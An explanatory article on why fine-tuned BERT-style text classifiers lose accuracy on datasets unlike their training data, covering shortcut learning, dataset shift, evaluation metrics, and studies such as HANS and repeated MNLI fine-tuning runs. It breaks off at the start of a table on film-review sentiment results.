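# Why fine-tuned BERT-style classifiers fail on text unlike their training data

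## How a classifier is fine-tuned, and what a held-out test does not measure

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a product review, hateful or harmless for a social media post, or human-written or machine-written for an essay. Since 2018, a common way to build one has been to take a neural network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. Google's BERT set the pattern, and the term "BERT-style classifier" covers BERT and its relatives (such as RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DistilBERT) with a small classification layer on top.

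A BERT-style classifier often scores well on held-out examples from the dataset that supplied its training data (the source dataset) but much worse on a different dataset for what looks like the same task (the target dataset). Three causes produce such drops, and people often confuse them. The source dataset may contain patterns that predict its own labels but not those in other datasets. The two datasets may use the same label name for different things. The cut-off score that worked on the source may also be too high or too low for the target. Telling these causes apart requires understanding how the classifier is trained and what the held-out test measures.

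### From pretraining to labels

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained BERT on a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged. The network then has to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and it needed no human labels. At the same time, they trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text, an exercise RoBERTa later dropped.

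BERT outputs a vector for every token, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of the model. Each input starts with a special token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole text. The classification layer multiplies this vector by a single matrix, with one row per label, to give one score per label. The softmax function (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their sum) turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the classification layer adds 1,536 new weights to the 110 million pretrained ones.

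Fine-tuning then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confident mistake, with a probability of only 0.01 on the correct label, gives 4.6. The optimiser adjusts all the weights, old and new, to reduce the average loss. Devlin and colleagues trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, on each of their main language-understanding tasks, and estimated that any result in the paper could be replicated in an hour on a single cloud processor.

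The fine-tuning recipe has hardly changed. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) applies it to ModernBERT-large, a newer encoder with 395 million weights, adding one linear layer and softmax on the summary vector and training all the weights for three epochs. Large generative models have not made this approach obsolete. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends encoders where the input is bounded and the output is a label, partly because they cost less to fine-tune. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of encoders and left-to-right generative models matched in shape, data order and training recipe, in which the encoders did better on classification and retrieval and the generative models did better on generation.

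The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies in the training data, given the features the network can extract. The loss does not distinguish features that belong to the task from features that happen to accompany the label. A shortcut is a feature of the second kind, which predicts the label in the source dataset but may not predict it in other data.

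### What the random split holds constant

Before training, the developer usually shuffles the dataset and sets part of it aside. This held-out split comes from the same websites, the same annotators and the same months as the training examples, and its score is the one that papers and product pages tend to quote. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution generalisation, to new examples from the same distribution as the training set, from out-of-distribution generalisation, to examples from a different one. A random split tests only the in-distribution kind. (It can fail even at that if near-copies of training texts land in the test portion.)

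Shuffling the data also discards useful information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original scans came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This made the two sets comparable but removed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

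*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random splits gave more optimistic estimates of performance on all seven. One task was to detect whether two adjacent words in a sentence from a book had been swapped. On a random split, the classifier removed about 80% of the errors that random guessing would make, but on sentences from another collection of books it removed 45%. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 72%. The experiment used a frozen BERT with logistic regression on top, so it does not measure fine-tuning directly. Even so, the drop occurred on sentences that any user would expect the system to handle.

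### Three things that can change between datasets

If x is a text and y is its label, a dataset has a distribution of texts p(x), a distribution of labels p(y), and a probability of each label given the text, p(y|x). The usual terms for changes in these distributions follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given a text, p(y|x), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates this with sentiment on two social media platforms, where people write different posts but a given post would express the same sentiment on either one.

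Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in the class proportions, p(y), while the way texts of each class look, p(x|y), stays the same. This is the simplest way for a decision threshold to become wrong. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives accurate probabilities and flags every text that scores above 0.5. It is then used at a site where 5% of texts are positive. The network separates the classes as well as before, but by Bayes' rule the odds that each text is positive are multiplied by 0.05/0.95. A text that scores 0.5 now has a 5% chance of being positive, and a text must score 0.95 to have an even chance.

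Concept shift is a change in the rule p(y|x). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-ray patterns that were labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In text, the more common form is a label-definition mismatch, where two groups of annotators defined "hateful" or "argument" differently. No training method can eliminate the errors this causes. If two datasets contained the same texts but disagreed on the labels for 20% of them, any classifier's error rates on the two would add up to at least 20%.

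When a classifier fails because a shortcut stops working, the change in the data can still formally count as covariate shift. For example, if most of the complaints in a review corpus concern one shop, the shop's name predicts "negative". In another corpus, the name may not predict the label, but somebody reading whole reviews would label them the same way in both, so formally only p(x) has changed. For a classifier that relies on the shop's name, however, the relation between its evidence and the label has changed. Covariate shift therefore includes both harmless changes, such as new product names, and changes that make the classifier fail.

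Two real datasets usually differ in more than one way, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find the assumption of pure covariate or pure label shift insufficient for common tasks. Language research has still concentrated on covariate shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found that the vast majority of studies consider it, and that a growing share assume some shift without examining how the test data relate to the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats its whole subject as covariate shift. This focus overlooks differences in how datasets define their labels, which are much of the problem in some of the best-known cases.

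### Protocols and scores

The most informative test is a cross-dataset matrix. Researchers train a separate classifier on each of several datasets, test every classifier on all of them, and put the scores in a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. Scores along a row show how one classifier performs on different test datasets, but a score can be lower just because that test dataset is harder. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test dataset stays the same and only the source of the training data changes.

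In the other common protocol, leave-one-dataset-out, researchers train a classifier on all the available datasets but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset. This more closely matches the situation of someone about to use a classifier on a new kind of data, but it does not show which of the training datasets helped.

Different scores reveal different failures. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It does not depend on a threshold, and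 random guessing gives 0.5. When false alarms are especially harmful, researchers prefer the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). They set the threshold so that 1% of negatives are wrongly flagged, then report the share of positives that score above it.

These metrics can diverge sharply for the same classifier. A classifier that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives has an accuracy of 90% and a macro F1 of 0.90 when the classes are balanced. If only 5% of the texts are positive and nothing else changes, accuracy and AUROC stay the same, but two thirds of the flagged texts are now false alarms, F1 on the positive class falls to 0.47, and macro F1 falls to 0.71. This nineteen-point drop in macro F1 comes entirely from the change in class balance, though in a table of scores it would look like a failure to generalise.

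Low accuracy with high AUROC suggests a problem with the threshold, while low AUROC suggests a problem with the features or the labels. The meaning of TPR at 1% FPR depends on how researchers set the threshold. If they set it using negative examples from the target data, the metric measures only ranking. If they reuse the threshold from the source data, the result also depends on whether that threshold still suits the target data.

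### Two things called overfitting

People usually say a classifier has overfitted when it does well on text like its training data but badly on other text. The term covers two different faults, and a held-out split detects only one of them.

The older sense is memorisation. The network stores the answers to individual training examples, which don't help on texts it has not seen, so the gap between the training score and the held-out score grows. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, observed this in BERT when they trained it to mark names in news text with up to half of the training labels deliberately scrambled. Both scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off. During this plateau, the network ignored the false labels almost entirely. With 30% of the labels scrambled, the validation score was only 0.9% lower than with clean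 data. The validation score dropped later, when the network started to memorise the false labels.

With clean labels, held-out accuracy never dropped, however long training lasted. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, similarly found that twenty epochs on a small inference dataset of about 2,500 training pairs drove the training loss to nearly zero without lowering development accuracy. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019), training for twenty epochs beyond the usual five barely changed performance on a paraphrase dataset.

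Memorisation lowers the held-out score mainly when there are wrong labels to memorise. The plateau may also be partly due to the artificial noise, since *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that networks memorise real annotation errors immediately and simulated ones only after a delay. For a BERT-style classifier trained for three epochs on reasonably clean data, memorisation is a poor explanation for a thirty-point drop on another dataset.

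The second fault is learning a pattern that holds throughout the source dataset. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from overfitting by where the learned feature fails. An overfitting feature works on the training set but fails on the random test split, while a shortcut feature works on both and fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with this layout easily, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned to use location, which worked on the held-out pictures because they had the same layout as the training pictures.

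### A worked example

A hypothetical example with two features illustrates the size of the effect. The two labels are equally common. Each text contains a real signal, which points to the correct label 85% of the time in any corpus, and a shortcut, which points to the correct label 95% of the time in the source corpus. Given the label, the two features err independently.

Because of that independence, the log-odds for a label are the sum of one term per feature. The signal contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 in the direction it points, and the shortcut contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. These weights minimise cross-entropy. When both features point the same way, the total is 4.68, a probability of 99.1%. When they conflict, the total is 1.21 in the shortcut's direction, so the classifier gives the shortcut's label a probability of 77%, which is correct on the source corpus.

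The table lists the four possible cases for the source corpus and for a target corpus where the shortcut agrees with the label half the time and so is uninformative.

| Signal | Shortcut | Share of source texts | Share of target texts | Classifier's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 80.75% | 42.5% | right |
| wrong | right | 14.25% | 7.5% | right |
| right | wrong | 4.25% | 42.5% | wrong |
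| wrong | wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% | wrong |

The "right" rows add up to 95% on the source and 50% on the target. A classifier that used only the signal would score 85% on both. Someone who followed correct procedure and chose the classifier with the higher held-out score would pick the one that is right only half the time on the target.

The source classifier's confidence also does not reveal the failure. On the target, it still assigns its answers an average probability of 88%, although half of them are wrong. AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.675, which is above chance because the classifier still gives the signal some weight. The best possible threshold on the target raises accuracy only to 67.5%, well below the 85% achievable from the signal.

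Now train a second classifier on the target corpus. There the shortcut's weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so this classifier uses the signal alone, and the cross-dataset matrix looks like this:

| Trained on | Tested on source | Tested on target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source corpus | 95% | 50% |
| Target corpus | 85% | 85% |

The score drops 45 points along the top row. Training on the wrong corpus lowers the score by 35 points in the right-hand column. The other ten points of the drop come from the shortcut, which raises the score on the source without reflecting skill at the task.

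Collecting more source data does not change this. In 1,000 texts, the shortcut and the signal conflict about 185 times, and the shortcut is right in about 142 of those. In 100,000 texts, they conflict about 18,500 times and the shortcut is right in about 14,250. The ratio is the same, so the best weights are too. The extra data only brings the estimates closer to 1.73 and 2.94, and a larger held-out split only measures the 95% accuracy with a smaller error bar. Stopping the training earlier or later does not fix the problem either, because the weights that minimize the loss favor the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally, without giving figures, that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Adding a different kind of data, from a second source with a different shortcut, could shift the weights.

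Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this calculation, using images and a small network instead of text and BERT. They labelled MNIST digits as low or high, then flipped a quarter of the labels, so that the digit matched the label 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A classifier that used only colour would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. When trained on grey images instead, the same network scored 73% in the test.

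The example simplifies by treating the signal as 85% reliable. A careful reader of the full text would usually get the label right far more often, so the 85% has to represent how reliably this network can extract the signal, which depends on pretraining. If a better encoder could read the signal correctly 96% of the time, the signal's weight would be 3.18. It would then outweigh the shortcut whenever the two conflicted, and the classifier would score 96% on both corpora with no change to the data. This is the best argument for expecting stronger models to generalise better. However, Arjovsky and colleagues observe that spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon, so the shortcut tends to have an initial advantage.

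The example also has only one shortcut, which is strong enough that an alert developer might notice it. Weaker shortcuts can mislead a classifier in combination. Two independent shortcuts that each agree with the label only 80% of the time get a weight of 1.39 each, less than the signal's 1.73, but when both point to the same label, their combined weight of 2.77 exceeds the signal's. A dataset can therefore mislead a classifier without containing any single feature that looks alarming, and the people who write and label the examples may introduce dozens of these weak shortcuts without noticing.

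## Language inference: classifiers that judge by word overlap

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". If the premise says that the speaker lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis says that the speaker owns a house there, the label is neutral. Researchers have traced the shortcuts classifiers use in this task to the people who wrote the sentences.

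### What the crowd workers wrote

The two dominant datasets are SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018). SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs and uses photo captions as premises. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs and draws its premises from several genres. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. This method produced balanced classes cheaply, and it meant workers knew the label before writing each sentence.

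*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers had habits for writing each type of sentence. They wrote entailed sentences by removing detail, so that a woman talking to two men became "at least three people". They wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose, such as providing for her family, and contradictions by adding "not". The paper calls these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning shortcuts created by how annotators wrote or labelled the examples.

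Some of the annotators' habits probably came from their instructions. The SNLI guidelines used an example sentence about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier only counts words and word pairs.

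| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis-only classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Without a premise, the classifier has nothing to infer from, so any accuracy above the first column comes from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" suggest contradiction, as does "sleeping", which rules out most activities in a photo caption. "Because", "tall", "sad" and "favorite" suggest neutral. Length is another cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. The five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI each appear in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier reaches 67% by combining many weak cues.

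The hypothesis-only score shows that the shortcuts exist, but a classifier that sees both sentences might not rely on them. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT does. They searched the training hypotheses for short phrases that strongly predict one label. In SNLI, 99.7% of the hypotheses that begin with "Nobody" are contradictions, and so are 85.2% of those that mention video games. They then picked out easy test examples, where every such phrase points to the correct label, and hard ones, where every such phrase points to a wrong label. BERT scored 98.2% on the easy SNLI examples and 71.2% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 95.2% and 75.0%.

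These gaps probably overstate the reliance on phrases, because mislabelled examples are likely to end up in the hard group. The SNLI groups contain 1,760 easy and 327 hard examples. If 3% of the labels across both groups were wrong at random, more than 50 of the hard examples would be mislabelled, and BERT got only about 94 of the hard examples wrong. A cleaner test needs examples whose labels are beyond dispute and on which the shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

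### HANS: three rules that usually work

The workers also had a habit of writing entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. With balanced classes, a hypothesis that uses only premise words is entailed about 96% of the time.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers had learned this regularity as a rule, and built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to check. HANS targets three such rules. The lexical overlap heuristic treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to appear in the premise as an unbroken string. The constituent heuristic further requires that string to be a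 complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. For each rule, the table gives an example on which it fails, the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it, and the accuracy of a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Heuristic | Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT, entailed cases | BERT, non-entailed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
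| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 HANS examples from thirty templates, 1,000 from each. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a classifier could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, and a prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. In half of the examples, the premise entails the hypothesis. Random guessing would score 50% in every cell of the last two columns, but BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. The same classifier scored 84% on the MNLI test set that papers usually report.

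The table shows that only 261 pairs, or 0.07% of the MNLI training set, contradict the lexical overlap rule. Training did not remove the rule because getting all of these pairs wrong adds almost nothing to the average loss. In 133 of them, the premise also contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

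Pretraining probably gave BERT the information it needed to tell subjects from objects, but fine-tuning on MNLI did little to make it use that information when choosing a label. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained network did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires this distinction. Yet the fine-tuned classifier scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% in all six cells and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The improvement was partly superficial, however. When they left entailed passives out of the added examples but kept non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, presumably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

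### The same training, a hundred times

The HANS scores above come from one fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained BERT and using the same MNLI examples for three epochs. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the small classification layer and the order of the examples.

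On the MNLI development set, used as the held-out test, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 classifiers got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong, and two classifiers picked at random gave the same label 93.1% of the time. But on the HANS cases where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks these cases down by construction.

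| Construction | Example (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
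| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the simplest construction, which only requires noticing who visited whom, one classifier got every case wrong and another got 66.2% right, even though their MNLI scores were too similar to tell them apart.

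In the previous section's two-feature example, one set of weights minimised the loss, and it favoured the shortcut. In MNLI, so few training pairs separate "all the words match" from "the words match and stand in the right relations" that both rules reach nearly the same loss. The training data therefore do not determine which rule the network learns, and details as arbitrary as the order of the examples can affect the result. The passives are an exception, because every run did badly on them, getting at most 4% right.

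Some differences between training runs are luck with a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows how to separate this luck from real differences in quality. If errors on different examples were independent, the test error over *n* examples would have a variance of (1/*n*²) Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the share of runs that get example *i* wrong. Only the variance above this amount, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1), reflects differences that would persist on new data from the same source.

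Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a paraphrase dataset. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimates that the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only 0.21. The runs in the top 15% on the validation set beat the average on the test set by just 0.09 points, so picking the best of many runs barely improved test scores. The larger BERT had a real standard deviation of 2.08 points because its fine-tuning is unstable. Among image classifiers, the real differences were small on ordinary test data but several times larger on data from a shifted distribution, and Jordan does not settle why.

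The same reasoning applies to the 100 BERTs. Since two runs disagree on 6.9% of the MNLI examples, independent errors would give their MNLI scores a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points, and the observed spread is only slightly larger. Most of the range from 83.6% to 84.8% is therefore probably due to which examples happened to be in the test set. For the 1,000 subject-object swaps, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The observed standard deviation is 17 points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples.

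### Two valleys in the loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of these differences in the weights of the same 100 classifiers. They took the weights of two classifiers, θ_A and θ_B, and computed the MNLI loss for the mixtures αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α going from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low throughout, the two classifiers lie in the same valley, or basin, of the loss, and if it rises in the middle, a ridge separates them.

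The classifiers fell into two clusters. The smaller one, with 12 members, averaged 9.6% on the HANS cases where judging by word overlap gives the wrong answer, and the larger one averaged 30.1%. Their accuracies on held-out MNLI examples were 83.9% and 84.4%. Held-out accuracy is therefore slightly informative about which rule a classifier learned, but the half-point difference is about 49 of the 9,815 examples, and would be five on a test set of 1,000.

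The larger cluster had not learned the correct rule either. Its classifiers used some grammatical structure, but they tended to rely on the constituent heuristic. Classifiers in the smaller cluster did better on cases where that heuristic fails, apparently because they treated a sentence as an unordered set of words and did not detect its grammatical units. More training is unlikely to move a classifier from one cluster to the other. When Juneja and colleagues followed 100 paraphrase classifiers through fine-tuning, those near the boundary sometimes switched clusters, but those deep inside a cluster became more settled there.

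The two basins appear to explain only about 30% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. Scores within the larger cluster still have a standard deviation of 11 points. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models showed no clear clusters and did better on lexical-overlap cases, so the split may occur only in models with less pretraining.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested where in the network this difference lies by joining the early layers of one of the 100 classifiers to the late layers of another and measuring MNLI accuracy. Joins in roughly the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy. Later joins reduced it sharply, but only when one half came from a classifier that did relatively well on lexical overlap and the other from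 one that did badly. Even the better group scored at most about 50% on lexical overlap. The results fit the idea that the classifiers share most of what they learned in pretraining but differ in how their last layers use it.

### A few hundred counterexamples

If the training data contained no counterexamples at all, it would be surprising that any run got 66% of the swaps right. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that the few counterexamples in MNLI account for nearly all such success. They count 727 non-entailed training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. (This is more than the 261 in the table above, probably because the two groups matched words differently.)

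To test the idea, they removed non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and at 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained networks scored close to 50%, no better than networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower accuracy. Pretraining therefore seems to help a network learn from rare counterexamples, but helps little when the training data lacks them.

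Better pretraining helps more, as the averages over five runs show. The first row is a BERT that started from random weights.

| Network | MNLI | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Half of the examples in HANS are entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall. The 100 BERTs averaged 57%, with about 98% on the entailment half and 15% on the other.

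Longer training probably explains part of the difference between that 57% and the 62.5% in the table. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to twenty epochs instead of three. MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than fifteen epochs to approach zero. Unlike the classifier in the two-feature example, BERT can learn to recognize the exceptions, but it does so only after the held-out score has stopped improving, which is when developers usually stop training.

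A few counterexamples in the training data are not always enough. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The matching test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data include 247 counterexamples of this kind, yet BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, no better than the 40.6% of a BERT without pretraining. When they trained networks directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and networks seem to need more examples to learn more complicated patterns.

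### Is HANS too artificial?

HANS consists of sentences that people are unlikely to write, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists". BERT may fail on them because they are strange. If so, its scores would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

Human results count against this. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowd workers, who averaged 76%, well below the 92% that workers in another study had reached on MNLI, so the sentences are harder for people. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were on non-entailed pairs. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%, so the labels are sound and a mismatch in label definitions cannot explain BERT's failure.

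The same error occurs on sentences that weren't generated from templates. In one MNLI pair, a character leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 BERTs got it wrong. The PAWS questions are also close to natural text, and the networks did worse on them than on HANS. Training on HANS-like examples also helped on a separate set of sentences that compare two things and use different vocabulary. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed cases rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. This improvement suggests that HANS measures more than the oddity of its own templates.

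The objection is right about frequency, since half of HANS contradicts the overlap rule, against less than 0.2% of MNLI by either count. A classifier that fails HANS completely could still do well on another inference dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way as MNLI. The failure becomes serious when the target data contain many sentences that reuse the same words to say something different. Checking summaries against their source articles is a likely case, because a false summary often consists almost entirely of words from the article.

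### Newer models

Recently fine-tuned BERT models still fail on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT-base on MNLI ten times. The models averaged 84% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and labeled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment". In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of the same network gave 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap cases, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. The paper uses these figures as the baseline for a debiased training method.

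Large generative models do much better without any fine-tuning. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sentence pairs with only an instruction, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%. GPT-4o is several generations old, so current models probably do better still. But a higher HANS score doesn't always reflect better reading. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like encoding of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87% and its MNLI score fell to 75%. They traced the HANS gain to the encodings, which exaggerated small differences in wording. This pushed the model towards answering "not entailed", the correct answer for half of HANS.

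Large models can also get MNLI answers right from incomplete sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports tests in which all the nouns were missing. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool a classifier, the three models kept between 23% and 26%. The contrast suggests that, even for models of this size, MNLI sentences contain more clues to the answer than they should. It does not show which clues the models use, and since MNLI has been public since 2018, they may have memorised some of the answers.

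GPT-4o's HANS score also doesn't show how a large model would behave after fine-tuning on a dataset with a strong shortcut. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* by fine-tuning LLaMA 3.1 8B, a generative model more than seventy times the size of BERT-base. In one experiment, every training example fitted two rules equally well: add two to the first number, or subtract two from the second. On test cases where the rules give different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. In another experiment, the model learned to choose among five diagnoses from clinical notes, some of which included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. It scored 65.8% on test notes without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same notes with a misleading one. Some of this tendency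 to follow suggestions may predate the fine-tuning, but the training data favored keeping it.

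## Reviews and other everyday text: when the drop is small

BERT-style classifiers often lose only a few points of accuracy on text that nobody selected to exploit their shortcuts. A sentiment classifier, for example, may be applied to shorter reviews or to reviews of a different kind of product. Most target datasets are of this sort, whereas McCoy and colleagues built HANS to make classifiers fail.

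### Film reviews, restaurants and letters

The best evidence comes from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which tested thirteen models on seven datasets. It created shifts by splitting a dataset, for instance by type of restaurant, or by pairing two similar datasets. In one test, BERT-base was fine-tuned on the MNLI pairs taken from telephone transcripts. It scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations. This test is fairly gentle, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all three genres under the same instructions. Their writing habits, and the shortcuts these created, carried over to the new genres.

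Film reviews are a harder test. SST-2 consists of short, pithy excerpts from professional critics, while IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa with two older methods. A bag-of-words model records which words occur but not their order. An LSTM processes words in sequence, and here it starts from pretrained word2vec vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context.

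| Model | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
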